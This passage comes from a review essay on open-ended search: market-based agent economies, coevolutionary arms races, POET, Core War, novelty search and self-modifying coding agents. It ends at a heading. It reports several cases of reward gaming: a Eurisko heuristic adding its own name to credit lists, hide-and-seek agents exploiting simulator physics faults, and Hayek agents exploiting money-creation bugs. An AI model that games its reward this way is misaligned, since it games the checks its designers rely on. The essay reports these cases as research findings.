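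Baum and Durdanovic hoped to get further with metalearning, in which agents learn to create better agents. They introduced creators, which searched other agents' code for patterns and replaced them instead of bidding, and which earned a share of their offspring's profits. As a control, they replaced each agent the creators made with an ordinary mutant. After a week, runs with real creators performed 30% to 50% better than the control, so the creators had learned something useful. But searching for patterns took so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler one without creators.

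### What happens when the rules break

Baum and Durdanovic also report what happened when they broke Hayek's rules, sometimes by accident.

One set of runs changed only the auction rule, picking each winner at random with probability proportional to its bid, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. These runs never solved goals of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. The change takes away the owner's right to refuse a sale. Suppose the owner of a promising position bids 8 to keep it, while 100 useless agents bid 0.08 each. The owner would always keep the position under the normal rule, but under the random rule it loses the position half the time and receives 0.08 for something worth 8.

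Creating money was just as damaging, whether newcomers received their starting money from outside the economy or, as happened more than once, a bug in the code created it. Each time, the agents quickly found ways to exploit the new source, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. If every newcomer arrives with 10 units of free money, for example, an agent can profit by selling worthless positions to naive newcomers without anyone solving a problem.

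The tax can also take money out of the economy too fast. When it exceeded about $10^{-5}$ per instruction, the economy collapsed to essentially random agents. A rough calculation suggests why. If 1,000 agents each run 500 instructions in each of 100 auctions, they run 50 million instructions in total. At a tax of $10^{-6}$, they pay 50 units to solve a problem that might earn 100. At $10^{-5}$, they pay 500, so they lose money even when they solve the problem.

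These controls support the theory because performance failed as the theory predicts. They would be stronger evidence if Baum and Durdanovic had given performance figures for more than the random auctions and had said how many runs of each kind they made.

#### Credit without ownership

In Holland's classifier systems, several rules are usually active at once and share any reward. Suppose two useful rules earn 10 together and receive 5 each. If a third rule also becomes active and interferes, so that the reward falls to 9, each rule receives 3. Selection will favour the third rule because it gains 3, even though it lowers the total reward. Baum and Durdanovic describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals gain by damaging something they share.

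Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, had a similar weakness. It searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) and gave each heuristic a worth score that rose with the discoveries credited to it. One newly created heuristic soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. In Hayek, an agent cannot claim a share of a finished result this way, because it has to buy the position before the reward arrives. Baum and Durdanovic list Eurisko among the systems without enforced property rights, along with Tierra, an artificial world known for its parasites.

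### An attempt to reproduce Hayek

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4, a later version in which agents are rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that Hayek4 evolved five rules that together could solve Blocks World at any height.

When Kwee and colleagues put those five agents in by hand, the system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. Progress became much slower when they allowed births, even without mutation. They suspected that the new agents disrupted the established ones, because each new agent automatically bid slightly more than everyone else and won. Starting from scratch, the system typically reached stacks of five and then got stuck. Kwee and colleagues found Hayek4 hard to reproduce and called making it stable "an art".

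Unlike the original, their version allowed each agent only one rule, paid a fixed reward of 100 whatever the height of the stack, and updated bids with an extra learning method. The failure also concerns a different system from the one that solved 200-block goals. Still, it suggests that Hayek's economic rules are not enough on their own, because the payments could sustain a good team once it existed but the market did not produce that team.

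The rebuilt system solved a small maze task that required memory. Two positions in the maze looked identical to the agents, but food lay to the east of one and to the west of the other. The agents could see the four neighbouring squares and could read or write one bit of memory. The population grew to 1,000 or more, but after about 1,000 problems it had shrunk to eight agents that reliably reached the food. Some of them only set the bit before the ambiguous position, so that a later agent would turn the right way. Setting the bit earned no food, so their income came from the next agent's bid. All the bids converged on 100, the value of the reward, as they should in a chain that always succeeds.

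### A market of language-model agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, applied the same idea to agents built on language models. All the agents in a population share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts. Most are deliberately limited, for example to a single search tool or to very short answers. The market works like this:

1. Each agent reads the current state and decides, according to its prompt, whether to wake up. The highest bidder among those awake acts.
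2. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that acts last collects the reward for the task.
3. Agents periodically pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear.
4. New agents come from small changes to a rich agent's prompt (exploitation) or corrections to the prompt of a failing one (exploration).
5. When a newcomer first wakes up, its bid is set just above the highest rival bid, and it keeps that bid for life.

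The last rule guarantees every newcomer a trial. A newcomer that bids too much for what it can do goes broke. One that makes a profit may have offspring that bid slightly more, so prices rise towards the value of acting even though no agent changes its bid. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the language model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best.

They tested the system in five domains. During the tests on new questions, they froze the population and stopped all payments.

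| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best run | 51.9%, single agent | Number of problems not reported |
| Financial research | 52.5% mean, 65.0% best | 45.0%, single agent | 20 questions |
| Scientific research | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best, self-improving agents (GEA) | 20 questions |
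| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, specialised search method (DOSA) | The 24 computations it optimised |
| Routing data between clouds, cost (lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best | 930, evolutionary coding agent (OpenEvolve) | The program it optimised |

Qi and colleagues' headline result on MATH, 57.0%, comes from their best run and beats the single agent. The mean across runs is eight points below the single agent, whose score they took from published results. Training did improve the population, which scored only 15.9% beforehand, but on average the market did not make up for the limits on its members.

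The financial and scientific results rest on very few questions. With 20 questions, each is worth five points, so the market's average lead over the single agent in finance is one and a half questions. In science, the market averages fewer than two correct answers. The best scientific score is the highest from several checkpoints, and choosing the highest favours whichever system's scores vary more.

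In chip design, the system improves on a single agent with the same language model by about 9%, so most of its advantage over DOSA does not depend on the market. The routing result looks stronger, with a clear lead over three attempts. Qi and colleagues say their system needed only 30 episodes, compared with 300 iterations for OpenEvolve, but one episode contained 22 separate actions, so the two counts do not measure the same effort.

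#### Does the market do the work?

To find out which parts mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time in the financial task. Without exploration the mean fell from 52.5% to 26.0%, and without exploitation to 33.5%. Without the auction it fell only to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question. These results support replacing and copying agents more than they support the auction. (The best score without the auction was 58.5%, which is impossible for a single pass over 20 questions marked right or wrong, so some "best" figures must be averages or include partial marks.)

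The system also seems to break Baum's rule that money must be conserved. In Hayek, parents pay their children's starting money, but nothing in the published algorithm for Economy of Minds deducts a newcomer's starting money from a parent. A newcomer's bid is higher than any rival's by design, and it goes to the agent that acted just before, even if the position is worthless. Opportunities of this kind destroyed cooperation in Hayek. Qi and colleagues prove that colluding agents die out if every surviving group of them loses money to the outside, but their accounting omits the money that new members bring into the group.

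The economy may have avoided collapse for several reasons. Rent removes some of the extra money. If an agent goes broke during a training task, the algorithm also resets the survivors' wealth and repeats the task, which cancels any payments they received from it. And the financial run had only 30 training tasks, whereas Hayek's agents had hundreds of thousands of problems in which to find a loophole. The outside money may even have made the system more stable. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean on MATH only from 43.9% to 41.8%, while too high a tax ruined Hayek. Charging parents for their children, with nothing else changed, would show how much the outside money matters.

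#### Specialists and reusable parts

In another run of the financial task, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to all four tools. Its lineage grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. Qi and colleagues suggest that the generalist's prompt had to cover too many duties, while each specialist's prompt became more precise about a single duty.

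The fixed bids may be another reason. Suppose one kind of position is worth 4 and another is worth 10. A generalist that bids 6 loses money on the first kind, and a specialist can outbid it on the second by bidding 9. Hayek's agents could adjust their bids to the state of the puzzle, but a generalist in this market can only decide whether to wake up, not how much to bid. The auction could therefore be penalising generalists in the way specialists need to survive. The experiment does not separate this effect from a real difference in skill.

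The chip-design runs produced a candidate for a reusable part. Many of the best designs used an "output-stationary" arrangement, which keeps each partial result in fast memory while the chip adds to it. The scorer rewarded only new records, whatever arrangement they used. On the four computations with the largest gains, the designs were 12 to 37.5 times better than DOSA's. But the paper's examples include the same design twice, once as 11.9 times better than DOSA's and once as 2.5 times worse, so these ratios seem to depend heavily on how well DOSA did.

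Repeated use of the arrangement does not prove that agents passed it on, because engineers already knew it and the language model may have learned it in training and produced it afresh each time. Qi and colleagues report that DOSA missed the arrangement, but the single agent is a more informative comparison because it used the same language model as the market. If that agent also found the arrangement, there is little reason to credit the market with it.

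The scientific task offers better evidence of inheritance. One family of agents, which worked through calculations, took part in nine of the eleven successful training episodes. Over five generations its prompt gained general checks, such as counting equations against unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. Agents with these checks succeeded in physics, chemistry and biology. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that any particular line in the prompt caused a success. Transfer could be tested inexpensively by giving the evolved prompt to a single agent outside the market and comparing it with the original prompt on several hundred new questions.

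## Do arms races keep producing new skills?

An arms race can produce a series of new skills, because each improvement on one side sets a harder problem for the other. But in the experiments so far, the series tends to slow down or stop when there is little left to learn in the game. Rivals can also cycle through the same strategies, each beating the one before, without either side getting better.

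### Evolving the tests

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used rivals to improve a search for sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any list with as few comparisons as possible.

A sorting network can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it fails only when the smallest number starts in position 3, which is true of two of the six possible orders. If the test contains only the other four orders, the faulty network gets a perfect score.

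Hillis's lists had sixteen numbers. The evolving networks soon sorted most of the test lists, so most tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones, and the search got stuck. Hillis then added a second population of "parasites", test lists that gained fitness when networks failed to sort them. In the three-number example, lists with the smallest number last would spread until the networks added the missing comparison, and then lists that exposed other flaws would spread. Hillis found that the parasites improved the search by keeping it from getting stuck.

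Unlike in most games, researchers can check progress here without reference to the rivals, because a network either sorts every list or doesn't.

### How arms races stall

An arms race can produce cycling, in which a population keeps returning to strategies it had abandoned. For example, suppose each new agent in rock-paper-scissors learns only to beat the latest one. If the first agent always plays rock, the next learns paper, the next scissors and the next rock. Every newcomer wins all its games against its predecessor, but the 300th newcomer plays exactly like the original agent.

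Forgetting is the loss of an ability that current opponents no longer test. A chess program that trains only against currently popular openings may lose to an opening that its earlier versions could handle. Cycling usually involves forgetting, but an agent can also forget an old defence while improving at everything else.

The third problem is loss of contact, which occurs when one side becomes so much stronger that all its opponents get the same score. In a population of 100 sorting networks, a test that 40 of them pass shows which network is better in 40 × 60 = 2,400 of the 4,950 pairs. If no network passes the test, it separates no pairs, and selection among the networks becomes random. Yet a parasite that gains fitness for every failure scores highest with that test. One remedy is to give parasites the most fitness for beating, say, three quarters of the networks. Experiments on sorting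 networks suggest that this can help.

### Past opponents, mixtures and leagues

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep old agents and make new ones play against them. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes two more formal versions, fictitious self-play and Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO).

In fictitious self-play, each newcomer learns the best response to the average of its opponents' past strategies. If the earlier agents in rock-paper-scissors comprise $r$ that play rock, $p$ that play paper and $s$ that play scissors, a newcomer's wins minus losses against them are

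$$\text{rock: } s-p, \qquad \text{paper: } r-s, \qquad \text{scissors: } p-r .$$

In a simple rock-paper-scissors example, the first agent plays rock, and each newcomer plays whichever move does best against all earlier agents. If two moves tie for best, the newcomer switches to the one the previous agent didn't play. The sequence begins with one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks and three papers, and it continues in threes. After 303 agents, there are 100 rocks, 101 papers and 102 scissors. The newest agent still plays a single move, so it is as easy to beat as the first. But a player that copies a randomly chosen member of the history is almost impossible to exploit. Over 303 games, the best reply to it wins on average only one more game than it loses.

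Playing past opponents therefore doesn't make the newest agent strong in a purely cyclic game, but it can in games that also involve skill, where the agent may find a strategy that works against every past opponent.

PSRO chooses the mixture more carefully:

1. All agents in the population play one another, and the algorithm records the results in a table.
2. It computes a mixture of agents that is a Nash equilibrium for that table.
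3. It trains a new agent to do as well as possible against the mixture, adds it to the population and repeats.

With only rock and paper in the population, the equilibrium is all paper, so the next agent learns scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is a third of each, and no new agent can do better than break even against it. PSRO can stop there because its goal is to solve the game, but an open-ended search is meant to keep finding new strategies.

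AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league with several kinds of opponent. All of them started from a network that had learned from human games. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three groups:

- **Main agents** train against themselves and all past players in the league.
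- **Main exploiters** train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** train against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Each agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter can then return to the starting network, which was trained on human games, and look for a new weakness instead of refining its last attack. An exploiter doesn't need to play well in general. If it wins by attacking very early, for example, the main agents have to learn a defence, and its frozen copy stays in the league to test whether they forget that defence.

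*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. These players were not part of the league in which AlphaStar trained, so the result is good evidence of skill at StarCraft. But the agents began with strategies from human games, so we can't tell from this result how much of that skill originated in the league.

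### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's best-known arms race began without human examples. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score, and neither team was rewarded directly for using objects. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, so the hiders had time to prepare.

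| Games played (approx.) | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Both | Running away and chasing |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and locking them |
| 100 million | Seekers | Using ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders | Moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing a locked ramp onto a box, then "surfing" the box to the shelter |
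| Later | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building |

The agents improved through reinforcement learning, with no births or deaths, and all shared one network. Hiders divided up the work by fetching separate boxes, but none was a lasting specialist.

The environment limited how many stages the arms race produced. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each side, only two stages appeared, although the agents were competing in the same way. Even in the full version, Baker and colleagues expected no more than the six stages, because the range of possible strategies is limited.

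Some of the skills depended on faults in the simulator. Box surfing works because an agent holding a box can stand on it and push itself along without touching the ground. Hiders also learned to leave the play area while shielded by boxes, and agents exploited small errors in the physics. Rivalry can remove some exploits, but only those that an opponent has some means of countering. Surfing hurt the hiders, which gave them a reason to lock the boxes.

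In another version, seekers earned points by collecting food, and Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build large forts around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. This was a good way to win, but not the construction skill the researchers wanted.

### Evolving environments with agents

The ceiling in hide-and-seek suggests changing the world as well as the opponents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with a simulated two-legged walker and obstacle courses. POET starts with a flat course and an untrained walker, and keeps up to 20 courses active, each paired with its own walker. It repeats three steps:

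1. **Create courses.** POET makes altered copies of courses whose walkers score at least 200. The changes affect the stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness of the ground. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and gives priority to unusual ones. When there are too many courses, the oldest disappear.
2. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own course.
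3. **Transfer.** POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET coevolves courses and walkers, but the two are not strictly rivals, because courses are not rewarded when walkers fail. Its limits on difficulty keep courses from becoming too hard for walkers to learn from, as they would if courses evolved like aggressive parasites.

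Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when a walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. They took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning method. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to stand still in front of an obstacle, because a fall took 100 points off their score.

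This shows that POET can solve courses on which its own learning method fails when starting from scratch, though another direct method might solve them. Wang and colleagues also chose the courses from those POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target set in advance.

A stronger control was a curriculum that moved from flat ground towards a chosen course in small steps. It often succeeded on the easiest of three groups of targets, but fell short on the two harder groups. Each curriculum received as much training as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors. But POET had also trained many other walkers without knowing which would be useful. A fairer comparison would divide the whole population's training among many different curricula.

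Transfers between courses seemed to matter a great deal. About half the attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded. In one case, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. Its offspring, on a course with small stumps, learned to stand up to jump over them. When a copy of the offspring returned to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the croucher after the same amount of training.

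When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group. But a successful transfer also reset the walker's learning rate and the size of its random trial changes to their high starting values, so runs without transfers had fewer of these resets too. Resetting the values without moving any walkers would show how much of the benefit came from the transferred skills.

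*Enhanced POET* (2020), the successor to POET, replaced the short list of obstacle settings with networks that generate the terrain, so the courses could vary more. The paper reports that the original POET still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

XLand extended the idea to multiplayer games in a 3D world. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The final agents could do a broad range of tasks held out from training, and failed completely only on a small percentage that were impossible for humans. AdA, the agent whose novelty ran out after about a month, came from the same line of work at DeepMind. More recently, researchers have used language models to write the competing agents, such as checkers players or programs that chase and evade one another.

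### Digital Red Queen

Kumar and colleagues used a language model to run an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the 8,000 cells of a simulated computer's memory. Each tries to be the last one running, for instance by writing an instruction that stops any program that executes it. Warriors can copy themselves, overwrite their opponents or change their own code during a battle.

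The name of the system, Digital Red Queen, comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. Each round works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones.
2. The warriors fight the champions of earlier rounds in a shared memory. At each moment, the surviving warriors divide the available points equally, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others.
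3. The algorithm keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type as a parent for further changes.
4. The best warrior of the round joins the history and never changes again.

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, evolving warriors separately against each of 294 fixed programs written by people. For 96.3% of those programs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9%. The collection's wide coverage came partly from different warriors handling different opponents.

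They then ran 96 longer runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They report 1,920 archives, which works out at 20 rounds per run. To measure how general a champion was, they tested it in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written warriors and calculated the share it beat or drew with. These results did not affect selection. The average share rose over the rounds, and one warrior that the paper presents as an example beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and drew with another 4.4%.

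This is reasonable evidence that the champions learned more than how to beat their own ancestors. The language model might have seen the human programs in its training data, but memory alone doesn't explain the result. Without evolution, a warrior it wrote beat only 1.7% of those programs on average.

It is less clear that a growing history caused the improvement. Generality rose at every history length that Kumar and colleagues tried, including one in which warriors fought only the previous champion, though older champions could still serve as parents. A longer history mainly reduced cycling. With a history of ten champions instead of one, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors triplets, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

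More rounds also mean more search. A run with the same total number of warriors but a fixed opponent would separate the effect of extra search from the effect of changing rivals, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one. Fixed opponents drawn from many human-written programs would be an even tougher comparison.

Champions from independent runs performed somewhat more alike over time, as their scores against the 317 human-written warriors varied less between runs. Their code did not become more similar, as measured by a language model's numerical summary of each program. Kumar and colleagues compare this to different animals evolving eyes independently.

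The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of it may come from the measurement, because warriors that beat nearly everyone have similar scores regardless of how they win. All the runs also used the same language model and instructions, so they were less independent than separate species. Within each run, champions changed less and less from round to round. This slowdown follows partly from the setup, since each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing history of opponents.

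### Worlds selected for novelty

*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) combines competition with selection for novelty. Its worlds are neural cellular automata, grids in which small neural networks update each cell based on its neighbours. Several networks compete in each world, using attack and defence values to claim cells, and gradient descent trains each network to hold more territory.

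Selection acts on whole worlds, whether or not any particular network wins. The system runs 30 worlds at once for 500 iterations. Every five iterations, it replaces about a quarter of the worlds, those with the lowest scores, with altered copies of high-scoring ones. The copies inherit the networks' learned weights and the current state of the grid.

The search selects which worlds survive by adding two automatic measures of novelty. The first compares statistics chosen by the researchers, such as each network's share of the territory and how much that share fluctuates, with those of earlier worlds in an archive. The second uses DINOv2, an image-recognition network with fixed weights, to compare how the worlds look at the same moment. Berdica and colleagues warn that DINOv2 may introduce a bias towards natural images.

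Across three runs for each number of networks, the average score first fell and then rose. The researchers saw moving spirals, amoeba-like shapes and clusters that shot out pieces to colonise distant territory. The original system mostly produced noise, and random settings given the same computation produced some regular cycles.

However, a rising score is weak evidence of endless novelty when selection favours that score. The archive also has a limited size and discards its oldest entries first, so a population could cycle back to patterns that disappeared long ago and keep a high novelty score. The visual measure would not detect this repetition either, because it compares worlds only with their contemporaries.

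Berdica and colleagues also measured two quantities that selection did not use directly. Several networks coexisted in nearly every frame, and the patterns remained between uniform order and pure noise. These results suggest that the worlds stayed active, but they do not rule out repetition. A better test would have a different image network, or people who did not know the order of the recordings, compare early and late recordings to find late patterns with no earlier counterpart.

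### Does winning require abstraction?

An agent that beats stronger and stronger opponents is getting better at the game, but it may not be learning anything it can use elsewhere. Baker and colleagues tested this by training hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same physics and similar objects. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents that had learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations.

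The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight in each direction. They ended up no better than untrained agents at building a shelter around an object, and took slightly longer to learn it. This is the most surprising result, since the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters.

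Tests on agents from different stages of the arms race gave similar results. Agents got steadily better at returning to their starting position, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. But first-stage agents, which had not yet started using tools, did about as well as later ones on the two building tasks. They were also the best at counting boxes, an ability that later agents lost, probably because they no longer used it in the game.

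Baker and colleagues suggest that the successful transfers reused general ways of representing the world, while the skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to carry over. Before training on a new task, they also replaced the last layer of each network with random values, which may have contributed to the failure by erasing part of a skill. The test therefore gives no evidence of a reusable building skill, but it doesn't rule one out.

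The Core War champions passed a transfer test within their own game, against new opponents and in one-on-one battles instead of crowded ones. It is unclear which parts of their code made this possible. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple linear model based on a numerical summary of the source code explained 46% of the variation in generality, so some features of the code are linked to generality. Researchers could run removal and transfer tests on single routines to see whether any of them is an abstraction. They would also need to check the instructions given to the language model, because these included several classic warriors as examples, and a routine that appears in many champions may have come from them.

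## What do archives and language models add to the search?

An archive keeps weak designs that may have strong descendants, and a language model proposes changes that work far more often than random ones. Coding agents that combine the two have more than doubled their scores on programming benchmarks, and some of the resulting designs also helped with other models and tasks. It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from the search rather than from what the language model had learned in training.

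### Why good designs can have poor ancestors

Researchers call a score deceptive when it favours agents that are close to the goal but far from a design that reaches it. Suppose a robot has to get out of a maze, and its score depends on its straight-line distance from the exit when time runs out. One robot drives into a dead end and stops behind a wall, 1 metre from the exit. Another takes the corridor that eventually leads out and stops 8 metres from the exit. Selection on distance keeps the first robot and deletes the second, although the second would get out if it kept following the corridor.

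Novelty search avoids this trap by ignoring the exit. It describes each robot by its behaviour, which in this case is the point $x$ where it stops, and scores it by

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the $k$ nearest stopping points in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots. If 50 robots have already stopped in the dead end, the next one to stop there scores almost nothing. A robot whose nearest predecessors stopped about 2 metres behind it scores about 2. The archive keeps the population from cycling back to places it has already left.

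In the hardest maze that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reported on in 2011, novelty search, which favours robots that stop in new places, found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting robots by their distance from the exit succeeded in 3 of 40, about as often as choosing parents at random. The maze's outer walls helped novelty search by limiting the number of new places to stop. In an open field, robots could keep finding new places without ever coming near the goal.

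### A grid of different solutions

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, does use a performance score, but it compares agents only with others that behave similarly. The designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid, and each cell stores the best agent of its kind so far. For a walking robot, the grid could have three body heights and three step lengths. After a few hundred trials, it might contain agents that cover these distances:

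| | Short steps | Medium steps | Long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 9 m | 6 m | empty |
| Half upright | 5 m | 4 m | empty |
| Upright | 2 m | 3 m | empty |

The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random, say the upright walker that covers 3 metres.
2. Copy the agent and mutate the copy.
3. Test the copy, recording its distance, body height and step length. Suppose it walks upright with long steps and covers 7 metres.
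4. Find the matching cell. If the cell is empty or its occupant does worse, store the copy there. Otherwise, discard the copy.

Here the cell is empty, so the copy goes in. A descendant might cover 12 metres with the same gait and replace it. An algorithm that kept only the two best walkers would have kept the two crouchers that cover 9 and 6 metres and discarded the copy before it could leave any descendants.

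A filled cell in MAP-Elites never becomes empty again, whereas fitness sharing can still lose a small niche by chance. But the designer of a MAP-Elites grid has to choose the features, cell size and score in advance. If the grid had recorded only step length, the 6-metre croucher would have replaced the 3-metre walker. Adding features to be safe soon becomes impractical. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, more than many runs could fill. When scores are noisy, an agent that had one lucky trial keeps its cell until another agent beats that score.

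### Language models as a source of variation

Random mutation suits lists of numbers better than program code, where changing a random character usually breaks the program. A language model trained on code and text that people wrote can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one in a single edit, or read an error message and fix the fault. An early system, Evolution through Large Models, used models trained on code to mutate programs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these models "intelligent mutation operators".

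DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) made the approach well known. In both, a language model receives good earlier programs and writes a new version, an automatic test scores it, and successful programs are used in later prompts. FunSearch evolves a single function inside a program that people wrote. It found a larger "cap set" (a set of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any known before. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method of its kind.

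However, a model can reproduce a solution from its training data, and that solution will score as well as one the search found. A new mathematical record is good evidence against simple recall because nobody had published the result, though the ideas behind it may be familiar. Most benchmarks provide no such evidence. Running the same model without selection, as Kumar and colleagues did in Core War, shows what selection adds, but the search could still help mainly by prompting the model to recall better ideas.

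### New algorithms or better settings?

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined what such systems change by recording 121 runs of four systems with five language models. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, and each run lasted 100 steps. Another language model labelled every edit by type, and in a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a person's for 74.5%.

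The most common edits were tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size or a time limit. Changes to a program's structure were less common but had 1.55 times the odds of improving the score. Many edits did both, so the labels do not show exactly how much of the progress came from new algorithms and how much from better settings.

A second experiment separates the two more directly. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, with a standard optimiser and 24 tests per program. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best score from its entire run. In the most extreme case, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 steps, and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

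On these problems, then, the later steps of evolution achieved little that low-compute tuning could not. The earlier steps may have found useful structures, since each tuned program already contained whatever the search had built by then. Tuning the starting programs in the same way would show how much those structures helped.

The runs also repeated a lot of work. About 30% of the lines edits added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. Some of these may be common lines that recur by coincidence, but the share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Few of the 100 steps contributed to the final program, which was typically six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests.

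Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 steps that had set a new best score and gave a model each step's prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. They conclude that the prompt mattered more than the particular program. The prompt includes the parent program, so this conclusion is hard to judge without the parent's score. If the parent had already reached 80% of the original score, a new program that reaches 76% is worse than its parent. None of these tests measures how many of the successful ideas came from the model's training data.

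### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an archive to evolve agents that rewrite their own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

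Each agent is a collection of Python code that directs a language model, including its prompts, tools and working procedure. An offspring inherits this code with one new feature, while the language model itself stays the same. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run shell commands, and it could view or overwrite files only as a whole. One iteration works like this:

1. The algorithm picks a parent from the archive.
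2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent adds this improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive permanently, even if it scores below its parent.

A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

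$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is its share of solved tasks and $n$ the number of its working offspring. In an archive of three agents, the chances could be:

| Tasks solved | Working offspring | $w$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |

The weakest agent is almost as likely to become a parent as the strongest, which has already had many chances. Unlike novelty search and MAP-Elites, this selection rule doesn't measure whether agents behave differently. An agent with no offspring gets the same bonus whether it is original or nearly identical to its parent.

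After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems in real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the same agent scored only 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Part of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% is probably luck. If an agent solves 31% of all tasks, its score on a random set of 50 has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and choosing the highest scorer from an archive favours agents that scored well by chance.

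The improvements included viewing selected lines of a file, replacing a specific piece of text, and having a language model choose the best of several attempts at a task. Designers of coding agents already knew these techniques, so the model may have recalled them. The search still had to identify which ones worked in this agent and how to implement them.

#### What the archive and self-modification contributed

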